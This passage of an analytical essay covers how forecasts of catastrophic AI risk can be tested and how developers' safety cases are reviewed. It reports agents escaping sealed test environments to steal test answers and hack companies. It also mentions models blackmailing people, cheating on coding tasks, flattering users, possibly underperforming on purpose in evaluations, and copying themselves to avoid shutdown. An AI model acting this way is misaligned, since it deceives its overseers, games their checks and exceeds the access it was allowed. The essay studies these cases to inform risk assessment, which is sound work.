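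It also leaves most of the disagreement in place. The tournament's AI experts gave about nine times the superforecasters' probability before the assumption and six times afterward. The groups mainly disagreed about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, as they did in the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report. A model's FrontierMath score measures neither. More capable AI might even help people defend themselves, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

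Forecasters who misjudged AI's capabilities, for example in mathematics, also haven't always been wrong about its effects on the wider world. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

The 1% and the 5% may be too low for the same reason that the original forecasts were. A forecaster who couldn't believe that AI would solve a Millennium problem may also fail to imagine what a system that surpasses the best humans could do, even when asked to assume that it exists. Yudkowsky argues that it is hard to update on an imagined event, and the conditional figures can't rebut this because they depend on the same forecasters' imaginations. His argument gives a reason to treat the figures as uncertain, especially the lowest ones, but no way to work out how far to raise them. It would apply equally to someone who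 imagines a powerful AI but not the defenses that people would build with it.

Forecasts of actual harm are a more relevant test than forecasts of benchmark scores, and LEAP's experts have made some. They gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. If several such events happen well before then, the panel will have underestimated harm as well as progress, and its 2% estimate will be much harder to defend.

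## Finding evidence that could prove a claim wrong before the deadline

Readers can check a forecast of 50 deaths by 2031 within five years. A forecast of extinction is much harder to check. Waiting for its deadline is a poor way to do it, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if it came true, and years without extinction are only weak evidence against it. Suppose a pessimist gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next decade and a skeptic gives it 0.5%. If both spread the risk evenly over the ten years, the pessimist gives a 94.9% chance of getting through the first five years without extinction, and the skeptic gives 99.7%. Five such years would therefore favor the skeptic by a factor of only about 1.05, and a reader who had been undecided between the two would end up 51% confident in the skeptic.

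Quiet years are even weaker evidence if the pessimist expects most of the danger later. If only two of the ten percentage points fall in the first five years, the factor drops to 1.02. The quiet years so far are weaker still because, as Scribner reports, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Anyone who agrees would have predicted survival so far, whatever they expect of the 2030s.

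A pessimist's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by a deadline should also fall as the deadline gets closer, even if they still believe in the same yearly risk. Someone who started at 10% for ten years should give 5.1% for the last five if the first five pass without a catastrophe. A reader who sees only the lower number may wrongly think the pessimist has changed their mind.

### What an indicator can do

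A better test is an *indicator*, an event that people can observe before the deadline and that is more likely if one side is right than if the other is. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after = odds before × P(event | catastrophe) ÷ P(event | no catastrophe)

An event might have a 50% chance of happening if catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the event happens, the estimated odds of catastrophe become five times what they were (50/10), and if it doesn't, they fall to five-ninths of what they were (50/90).

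| | Pessimist | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before | 25% | 1% |
| Estimate if the event happens | 62.5% | 4.8% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 15.6% | 0.6% |

The pessimist gives the event a 20% chance (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%). The pessimist's two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original one: 0.2 × 62.5% + 0.8 × 15.6% = 25%. This holds for any consistent person, so we can use it to spot one-sided claims. Somebody who would become more worried if an event happened has to become at least slightly less worried if it doesn't.

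This indicator changes both people's estimates without bringing them into agreement. The pessimist's odds start out 33 times as high as the skeptic's and stay that way, because both people multiply their odds by the same number. If the event happens, the gap between their probabilities grows from 24 to 58 percentage points. They would agree in practice only after enough evidence to push both probabilities close to 0% or 100%. But the event would still help an onlooker judge whom to trust. The pessimist gave it a 20% chance and the skeptic gave it 10.4%, so if it happens, the evidence favors the pessimist by a factor of 1.9.

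To converge, the skeptic and the pessimist need an indicator about which they make different predictions. Perhaps the skeptic is relaxed mainly because they doubt that AI systems will resist being switched off. They put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 5%, or 50% if catastrophe is coming. The pessimist puts it at 80%, or 90% if catastrophe is coming. If AI systems do resist by then, the skeptic's estimate of catastrophe rises from 1% to 10%, while the pessimist's rises only from 25% to 28%, because they expected the resistance anyway. Their odds of catastrophe then differ by a factor of 3.5 instead of 33. If AI systems don't resist, the skeptic's estimate falls to 0.5% and the pessimist's to 12.5%, and their odds differ by a factor of 27.

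### The search for cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such indicators through *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" specialists spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Even so, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the project's arguments.

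The participants also proposed *cruxes*, questions whose answers would greatly change their estimates, and preferred ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the cruxes were weak, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the best to close about 5% of the gap, roughly one percentage point out of 20.

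That figure partly reflects how they measured the gap. The concerned group's 20% makes up almost all of the gap in percentage points, so skeptics can change their minds a lot without closing much of it. A tenfold increase in the skeptics' estimate, from 0.12% to 1.2%, would close only 5% of the gap in points but 43% of it in log-odds. The 5% figure is also an average over possible answers. A question with a 5% chance of producing complete agreement, and no effect otherwise, would get the same score. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest looking for such "red and green flags", events that are unlikely but would move one side a long way.

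The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about how alignment research would go, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. Economic effects and many measures of AI progress hardly mattered to either group. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. An event before 2030 can't provide much evidence about whether that change will take two decades or four centuries.

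In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They asked which events, each at least 10% likely, would greatly change the interviewees' probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is high only if the answer would change people's estimates a lot and isn't already obvious.

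They compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The table gives scores as a percentage of the maximum possible value.

| Question | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
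| AI systems take away basic freedoms or property from many people in one country (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million (by 2050) | Interviews | 1.59% |
| "Superalignment" succeeds | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A machine passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | Platforms | 0.27% |

The ninefold improvement in informativeness is large, but it starts from a very low baseline and is based on difficult forecasts that eight people made very quickly. The platforms had also never tried to choose informative questions. The exact wording of the questions is probably the most reusable part of the study. For example, the question about basic freedoms resolves as "yes" if AI systems in one country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets that affect at least 1% of the population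 for over a year.

Nobody knows how far these questions overlap. If testers find AI seeking power, AI is also more likely to cause deaths, so two alarming answers may be little more evidence than one. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, too many for a person to consider. Alexander points out that an AI forecaster could estimate them all for slightly more money, although AI models are still weaker at conditional forecasts. He also warns that a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily reveal a cause. Even if blackmailing people in tests is a sign that an AI system is dangerous, training the system to pass that particular test may not make it less dangerous.

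### Smaller harms as tests

The two highest-scoring questions in McCaslin's study concern harm short of extinction. Harford's general argument for such questions is that people can observe smaller losses and may learn something about larger risks from them.

LEAP's question about an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage is one example. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its experts gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035. Since they gave a 62% chance that it happens by 2050, this implies about a 31% chance by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The outcome will be a fair test of the panel but will do little to settle the wider argument, because LEAP's superforecasters thought the event slightly more likely than the experts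 did.

The response to a deadly AI accident would be more informative, because LEAP's optimists and pessimists disagreed about how people would respond. The top question in McCaslin's table depends on the response as well as the deaths. LEAP also forecast one possible response, giving a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. If a deadly AI accident happened and no government acted, that would count against the optimists who are relying on governments to react.

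Whether an event counts as a disaster can depend on the details of the threshold. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, compares forecasts from prediction sites, including one on Manifold that requires $1 billion of damage and counts each death as $10 million. Deaths, illness or economic damage can also meet AIRO's thresholds.

| Forecast | Deaths | Or damage | Damage per death |
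|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| One of AIRO's thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Manifold's smallest disaster | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |

If an AI error crashed a train and killed 60 people, the crash would meet LEAP's criteria but might not meet Manifold's. A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage and killed nobody would meet only Manifold's. Anyone who cites "an AI disaster" as confirmation of their view should say which threshold it met and whether they chose that threshold beforehand.

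The survey of 272 experts offers an earlier test. MIT Sloan reports that their estimates of over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks assumed "business as usual", with no additional action to reduce the risks. If each of the 18 catastrophes has at least a 10% chance, the expected number within the five years is at least 1.8. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. LEAP's experts gave only about a 16% chance of even one $100 billion AI event by 2031. Both forecasts could be right if the 18 risks overlap almost completely or if people act to reduce them. Otherwise, one forecast will look much less accurate than the other in five years.

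A serious objection to all such tests is that harms from existing AI are weak evidence about systems nobody has built yet. titotal thinks a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from current technology. Some pessimists add that a superintelligent system would know that small disasters put people on guard and would avoid causing any until it could win.

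The objection that weak systems reveal little about powerful ones weakens alarming evidence as much as reassuring evidence. A pessimist who dismisses years of good behavior by weak systems can't treat one weak system's bad behavior as strong confirmation without explaining the difference. Smaller harms are most informative if AI becomes more powerful gradually, because some systems will then be able to do serious damage but not take over. Someone who expects a sudden jump should say so and offer the speed of AI progress as their indicator.

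### What the 2026 incidents showed

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of the sealed environment where OpenAI was testing its hacking skills, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). The agent was apparently looking for the answers to its test. Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). It wasn't the only one that summer. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

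Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for treating the lack of serious harm from the attack on Hugging Face as reassuring. Alexander, who writes the blog, compares this to a patient deciding that their cancer can't be so bad because the first symptom was a mild cough. He has a point if the danger grows with capability, because the first incident will then usually be mild. But we would also expect a mild first incident if the danger stays small, so the mildness hardly favors either side.

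In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander argues that nobody should have been surprised. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, had already warned that training AI systems to complete tasks would make them pursue success in ways their developers didn't intend. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had put this prediction in writing, and people who had thought such behavior far-fetched should move toward their view. But the details surprised even some people who worry about AI. Platformer reports that after METR published a 91-page investigation, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that LessWrong would have dismissed the story as "too on the nose".

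Optimists can also say that the incident fits their view. In November 2025, three critics of Yudkowsky and Soares had listed reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended, among the most plausible future risks from AI. An agent that steals the answers to its test is reward hacking. The safeguards were also partly off because OpenAI was measuring how well the agent could hack.

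If the optimists are right that developers can fix such problems as they appear, breakouts in comparable tests should become rarer over the next few generations of models, even as the models improve. If the pessimists are right that task training keeps recreating the problem, breakouts should continue or become harder to detect. Both sides could put numbers on these predictions now. The tests would have to allow for models that notice they are being tested, as OpenAI's o3 did.

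In reaction to the incident, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. Alexander interprets a post by Kokotajlo, a pessimist, to mean that the letter made Kokotajlo a few percentage points more confident that humanity will survive.

### Could anything prove the pessimists or the optimists wrong?

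In *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that testing it doesn't require an actual hostile superintelligence. They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or expect AI this capable to be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards claimed that their theory had allowed for this all along.

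Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since a poisoner would bring them too. The comparison isn't quite fair, because we have long experience of coworkers and hardly any have been poisoners. If a model would act friendly whatever its goals, its friendliness is weak evidence about them.

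The charge is stronger for bad behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users, and say that their theory predicts this. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are very human vices. Bad behavior can be strong evidence for the theory while good behavior is only weak evidence against it, but only if bad behavior is unlikely on both theories. If Yudkowsky and Soares's theory gives bad behavior a 10% chance and the rival theory gives it 2%, seeing it multiplies the odds in favor of their theory by five, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.92. If the chances are 90% and 60%, seeing it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and not seeing it would have divided them by four. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say which case is closer to their view before anyone could tell how much their examples support it.

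One reply to the charge that AI pessimists never predict anything is that a theory can only be tested against a particular rival. People who warned about AI years ago did make predictions that differed from those of people who expected it to remain a passive tool or to arrive centuries from now. But they may have made none that would distinguish their view from that of someone who also expected powerful, independent AI but thought it would turn out well. If both expect the same events right up to the end, nothing that happens before then can show which of them is right. This is a good defense against the charge, but it doesn't excuse a theory that would fit any behavior by any model.

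A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objected to its insistence that only empirical evidence counts. Theoretical arguments can count too, even if an untested one can't justify near-certainty. In September 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares returned to their case with Duncan Sabien in an anniversary post that shares the title of their book. They describe how AI agents had escaped, coordinated with one another and hacked companies over the summer. These events fit their theory better than a quiet summer would have, but without a probability written down in advance, readers can only guess how much better.

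Claims of safety can be just as hard to refute. Barnett and colleagues say that developers made language models far more controllable by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them. They expect this approach to keep working. After each new incident, a defender of this view can say that the safeguards were off, that the test environment had a flaw, or that nobody got hurt. Each excuse may be true, but a person who accepts one every time holds a theory as hard to refute as the one they criticize. To make their view testable, they could say how many breakouts, under what conditions and by what date, would convince them that fixing problems as they appear isn't working.

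The programmer Armin Ronacher comes closer to this than most optimists. In September 2026 he wrote down why he doesn't expect AI to cause extinction, so that he could look back on it in a year or two. Ronacher (2026) says in *P(doom)* that we aren't anywhere close to an agent hacking into the systems that run AI models to copy itself elsewhere and survive. An observer could check that. But he adds that it is "entirely in the realm of possibility" and that the companies' care with their intellectual property is mainly what prevents it. Because he doesn't give a probability and a date, he could say he had allowed for it if it happened next year.

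### Dated predictions, bets and scoring

Todd was able to compare forecasts with 18 months of AI progress because people had published numbers with dates. Several such predictions can provide much more evidence than one. Suppose a pessimist gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance, a skeptic gives each 20%, and six of them happen. That result is 3⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 46, times as likely under the pessimist's forecasts as under the skeptic's. If the ten events all depend on the same fact, the factor could be as low as three. Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration resolve in 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust the group that does better on them about 2100.

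A bet makes it costly to exaggerate, but a pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on extinction can't collect. The skeptic can instead pay in advance, with the pessimist paying back more if humanity has survived at the deadline. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

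Bets of this kind work badly for moderate probabilities. Suppose a skeptic pays a pessimist $1,000 now, and both could earn 4% a year elsewhere. At that rate, $1,000 grows to $1,480 in ten years. A pessimist who gives extinction a 10% chance breaks even by promising to repay $1,480/0.9, or $1,645, and a skeptic who gives it 0.5% breaks even at $1,488. Any repayment between those amounts suits them both. But the bet is then equivalent to a loan at 4.05% to 5.1% interest, and a pessimist might accept 5% just because they need the money. The skeptic also has to trust them to pay in ten years. Bets on indicators avoid most of these problems, because both people expect to be alive to collect.

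Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used to reward people for predicting one another's forecasts, also gives quick results. It can show whether skeptics understand what worries the other side, but it can't detect a mistake that everyone shares, because a participant who noticed the mistake would still score higher by predicting that the others would make it. It would be more useful to have each side predict how much the other will change its view after a particular event. Rosenberg and colleagues found that whether a participant's own peers would change their minds was one of the most informative cruxes for both groups.

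### A template for recording an indicator

A claimant can make an indicator hard to reinterpret by writing down the following before anyone knows the result. This invented example would turn Ronacher's remark into a proper test.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | AI kills all humans before September 2036 |
| The indicator | An AI system copies itself to a computer that its developer doesn't control |
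| What doesn't count | Copying that a person ordered, or copying within a sealed test |
| Deadline | December 31, 2028 |
| Who decides | METR or a government AI institute, in a published report |
| When the result is void | None of these bodies had access to the developers' records |
| Who is making the forecast, and when | Name and date |

Each person then adds their own numbers.

| | Pessimist | Skeptic |
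|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim today | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance of the indicator if the claim is true | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of the indicator if the claim is false | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of the indicator overall | 24% | 4.3% |
| **Probability of the claim if the indicator occurs** | **25%** | **7%** |
| **Probability of the claim if it doesn't** | **5.3%** | **0.2%** |

The top three numbers in each column determine the others, so nobody can choose a convenient update. If the skeptic can't imagine moving to 7%, they don't believe one of the numbers above it, and they should find out which before the deadline. If the indicator occurs, the ratio between their odds shrinks from 22 to 4.4. If it doesn't occur, the ratio grows slightly, to 27, so the pair would want a further indicator that the pessimist strongly expects and the skeptic doesn't.

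The exclusions and the rule for void results matter as much as the numbers. LEAP asked about governments restricting an AI system's *initial* release. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A lack of public news can also be misleading. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, but the company didn't start to explain publicly until late July. Anyone who scored an indicator in June from public news alone would have recorded that nothing had happened.

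## Writing the case down and having it reviewed

Companies that build AI rarely publish a p(doom), but they often claim that a particular model carries little risk of catastrophe. They make this claim to release the model, and other people will suffer too if the claim is wrong. Some companies now support it with a *safety case*, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The method comes from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts.

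### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a single *top claim*, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*). Sub-claims support the top claim, and each rests on further sub-claims or evidence. The developer also writes down its assumptions and lists *defeaters*, which are specific reasons a step in the argument might fail. It then has to answer each defeater with evidence, change the system, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

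A developer who wants to argue that a model can't give serious help with a biological attack first has to define "serious help". It might do so with this top claim: "In the next six months, nobody will kill 1,000 people with a biological weapon that they couldn't have made without this model." The rest of the case might look like this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
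| The model can't teach an untrained person the hard practical steps | Volunteers with the model do no better at harmless laboratory tasks than volunteers with a search engine | The harmless tasks are as hard as the dangerous ones | The volunteers had a week, but an attacker would have months |
| The tests reveal everything the model can do | Specialists tried many ways to get better answers from it | The model doesn't underperform on purpose | Somebody finds a way of prompting it that doubles its scores |
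| Filters block dangerous requests | Hired attackers failed to get past them | Real attackers are no more skillful | Somebody publishes a way around the filters |
| The filters cover every route to the model | Engineers checked a list of routes | The list is complete | Some users have a route that isn't on the list |

The table contains two separate arguments for the top claim. If the model lacks the ability and the tests would have revealed it, the claim holds even without filters. If the filters work and cover every route, the claim holds even if the model knows a great deal.

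Evidence that a model lacks a capability is often less direct than a laboratory trial. Epoch AI found that benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can grade, made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but a model that answers virology questions well may still be little help to someone struggling with laboratory work. For most of the other tests, the companies published too little for outsiders to interpret the results.

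The defeater about a missing route has a real example. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons hadn't run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had unfiltered access, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. Anthropic searched the transcripts afterward and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had overlooked these platforms in its February risk report, and it revised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

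### A risk report and its weakest step

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines another part of that February report, on automated research, much more closely. Anthropic's top claim was that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, carries a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, and that AI research is a good early indicator for other fields.

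Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer informative because its models scored near the maximum, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people initially chose an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

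The weakest step is the inference from this survey to "very low". The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would all have chosen it. METR also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, and that respondents could see from the survey's heading that it would help decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

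Even a perfect survey would not have settled whether the risk was low. AI systems could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating the research, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

METR nevertheless agreed with the top claim, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it arrived after the release, so it can't have justified the decision to release the model. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

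### How confidence reaches the top claim

If a top claim needs several parts to be true and they are independent, an assessor can multiply the confidence in each part. A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

confidence in the top claim ≥ 1 − (doubt about part 1 + doubt about part 2 + …)

If a case depends on seven parts, each held with 95% confidence, adding the doubts gives at least 65% confidence in the whole, however the parts are related. If the parts are independent, multiplying gives 70%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues worked through a seven-part fragment of a case, about whether a company could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline within a week. To reach 95% for that fragment alone, each part needed about 99.3%. They doubt that anyone can justify such figures for claims about future events.

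Multiplying also penalizes thorough authors who spell out many small steps, which is the multiple-stage fallacy again.

Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. In the biological example, suppose the four sub-claims, two for each argument, are independent and each 90% likely. The inability argument and the filter argument then each have an 81% chance of holding. Both fail only 3.6% of the time, which leaves 96.4% confidence in the top claim. If the two arguments always fail together, perhaps because the same overconfident team tested the model and the filters, confidence stays at 81%.

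An assessor can convert confidence in the argument into an overall risk estimate using the same soundness formula as for any causal argument. If a developer argues that the risk is at most one in 10,000, and the assessor is 95% confident in the argument but would put the risk at 2% if it failed, the overall estimate is about 0.11%. Reducing the claimed risk to one in 100,000 would barely change this, but raising confidence in the argument to 99% would lower it to 0.03%.

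Assessors often decline to give any such number. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation, and that tests showed it lacked at least one. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model fails at the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use.

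They used words instead of probabilities because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More importantly, the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing, which arithmetic can't settle. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look more rigorous than it is, and list weak defeaters that make it look better tested than it is.

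Those are good reasons to distrust a figure like 97.3%, but verbal estimates can be just as misleading. "Very low" could mean 1% or one in a million, and Anthropic's survey shows how easily people can mistake a vague answer for a reassuring one. A developer that can't defend a single number can still give a range and identify the step in its argument that it trusts least.

### Risk models and their disputed structure

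Safety cases don't usually estimate how often harm will occur. Jackson and colleagues suggest using risk models to supply those estimates as evidence. One common type of risk model is the *event tree*, which starts from an initial event and follows its possible consequences forward, whereas a fault tree works backward from the disaster.

In an invented event tree, a group tries to build a biological weapon with a model's help. There is a 5% chance that the filters miss its requests, a 10% chance that the help is enough for the group to succeed, and a 40% chance that the police don't stop it in time. The chance of an attack is 5% × 10% × 40%, or 0.2% per attempt. If the filters aren't running, the chance rises to 4%.

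Another team might draw a tree in which a blocked group can try a different company's model. If half of the blocked groups get equally good help that way, the chance of getting help rises from 5% to 52.5%, and the chance of an attack rises to 2.1%. Both teams could be right, because the first is estimating the danger from a single model and the second the danger from all of them. But they would give different advice, because filters that missed only 1% of requests would cut the first team's estimate by 80% and the second team's by 4%. Better police work would reduce both estimates by the same percentage.

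The experts at the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. They expected the field to need several models, and thought that agreeing on which safety measures work best might matter more than agreeing on the total risk. In this example, the case for better police work, unlike the case for better filters, holds whichever structure is used.

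Few people know enough about both AI and biology to estimate that 10%. Superforecasters are easier to find but may lack the technical knowledge. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had AI models play a panel of experts, using a version of the *Delphi method*. Panelists give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it means asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are. Jackson and colleagues report that such estimates can be consistent and plausible, though nobody has shown that they are accurate for AI risks.

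Engineers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, so modelers mostly have to test how much the answer changes when they alter an input. This can identify the inputs that most need better evidence, but a model can pass the test and still leave out the most important route to catastrophe.

### When authors want a yes

The main criticism of safety cases, which comes from the industries that have used them longest, is that authors who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and reviewers who expect it to be safe approve. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, and that the independent adviser had endorsed their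 work when it shouldn't have. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) draw on a 2025 review of nuclear regulation to warn that safety documents can stop reflecting what engineers and managers understand. They expect time pressure and AI-written documents to make this worse.

One remedy is to appoint reviewers whose job is to show that the system is unsafe, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defense roughly cancel out. They cite a missile defense system that outside reviewers found could launch by accident. But prosecutors can demand documents, whereas METR depended on what Anthropic chose to share and saw only summaries of the company's conversations with the five employees. Anthropic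 could also have vetoed publication of METR's review, though it did not do so or remove anything.

A reviewer who is looking for flaws will always find some, so the review has to grade them. METR rates each problem by whether it is likely to change the conclusion, and it did not give its most serious rating to any problem in Anthropic's case. Reviewers also need to be checked. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose testing them with a document that contains planted errors, to see whether they find every one. The group hasn't yet tried this, but it would be an easy way to detect reviewers who approve whatever they read.

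A written *counter-case* must make a structured argument against deployment, which goes further than listing objections. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues wrote three against DeepMind's case. They argued that behavioral tests can't establish that a model lacks an ability, partly because it might underperform on purpose; that human overseers get tired and trust machines too much; and that testing a product isn't enough unless someone also checks how the company works.

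The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight loss is below the $1 billion threshold for severe harm that the reviewers chose after finding none in DeepMind's paper. Both events were also accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could have gone unnoticed. But the CrowdStrike crash does show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, which is enough to return the burden of proof to DeepMind.

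A safety case also needs an expiry date and a list of events that would reopen it. DeepMind's reviewers wanted the safety case to state what behavior would invalidate it, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case assumes the model lacks. In its February report, Anthropic promised only that future reports would be more comprehensive if the company became less confident "for any reason".

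In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that senior staff disagreed about the change, and that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". If the company had committed in advance to reopening the case whenever a model escaped a sealed test, there would have been less to argue about. The top claim also needs protection from quiet rewording. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so a model could meet the old threshold but not the new one.

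### The promised auditors

Outside review may soon become more common, because six US companies have promised to bring in external auditors by December 31, 2026. An auditor can check whether a company does what it says it does. This check might well have caught the missing filters at Anthropic, because an auditor could have compared the list of routes to the model with the routes where filters were running. It wouldn't necessarily have caught the weak survey, which Anthropic carried out much as it described. An auditor has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion to find that kind of problem.

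The auditors' value will therefore depend on whether they can examine the argument as well as the procedures, see unredacted evidence, and publish without the company's permission. It will also depend on when they start. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, and METR needed seven weeks to get from Anthropic's confidential documents to a finished review, so an auditor who starts on release day will mostly be reporting on a model that people are already using.

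A body with the power to order a review may not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it didn't do so in August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the Trust should at least request one next time.

### What someone claiming a high risk would owe

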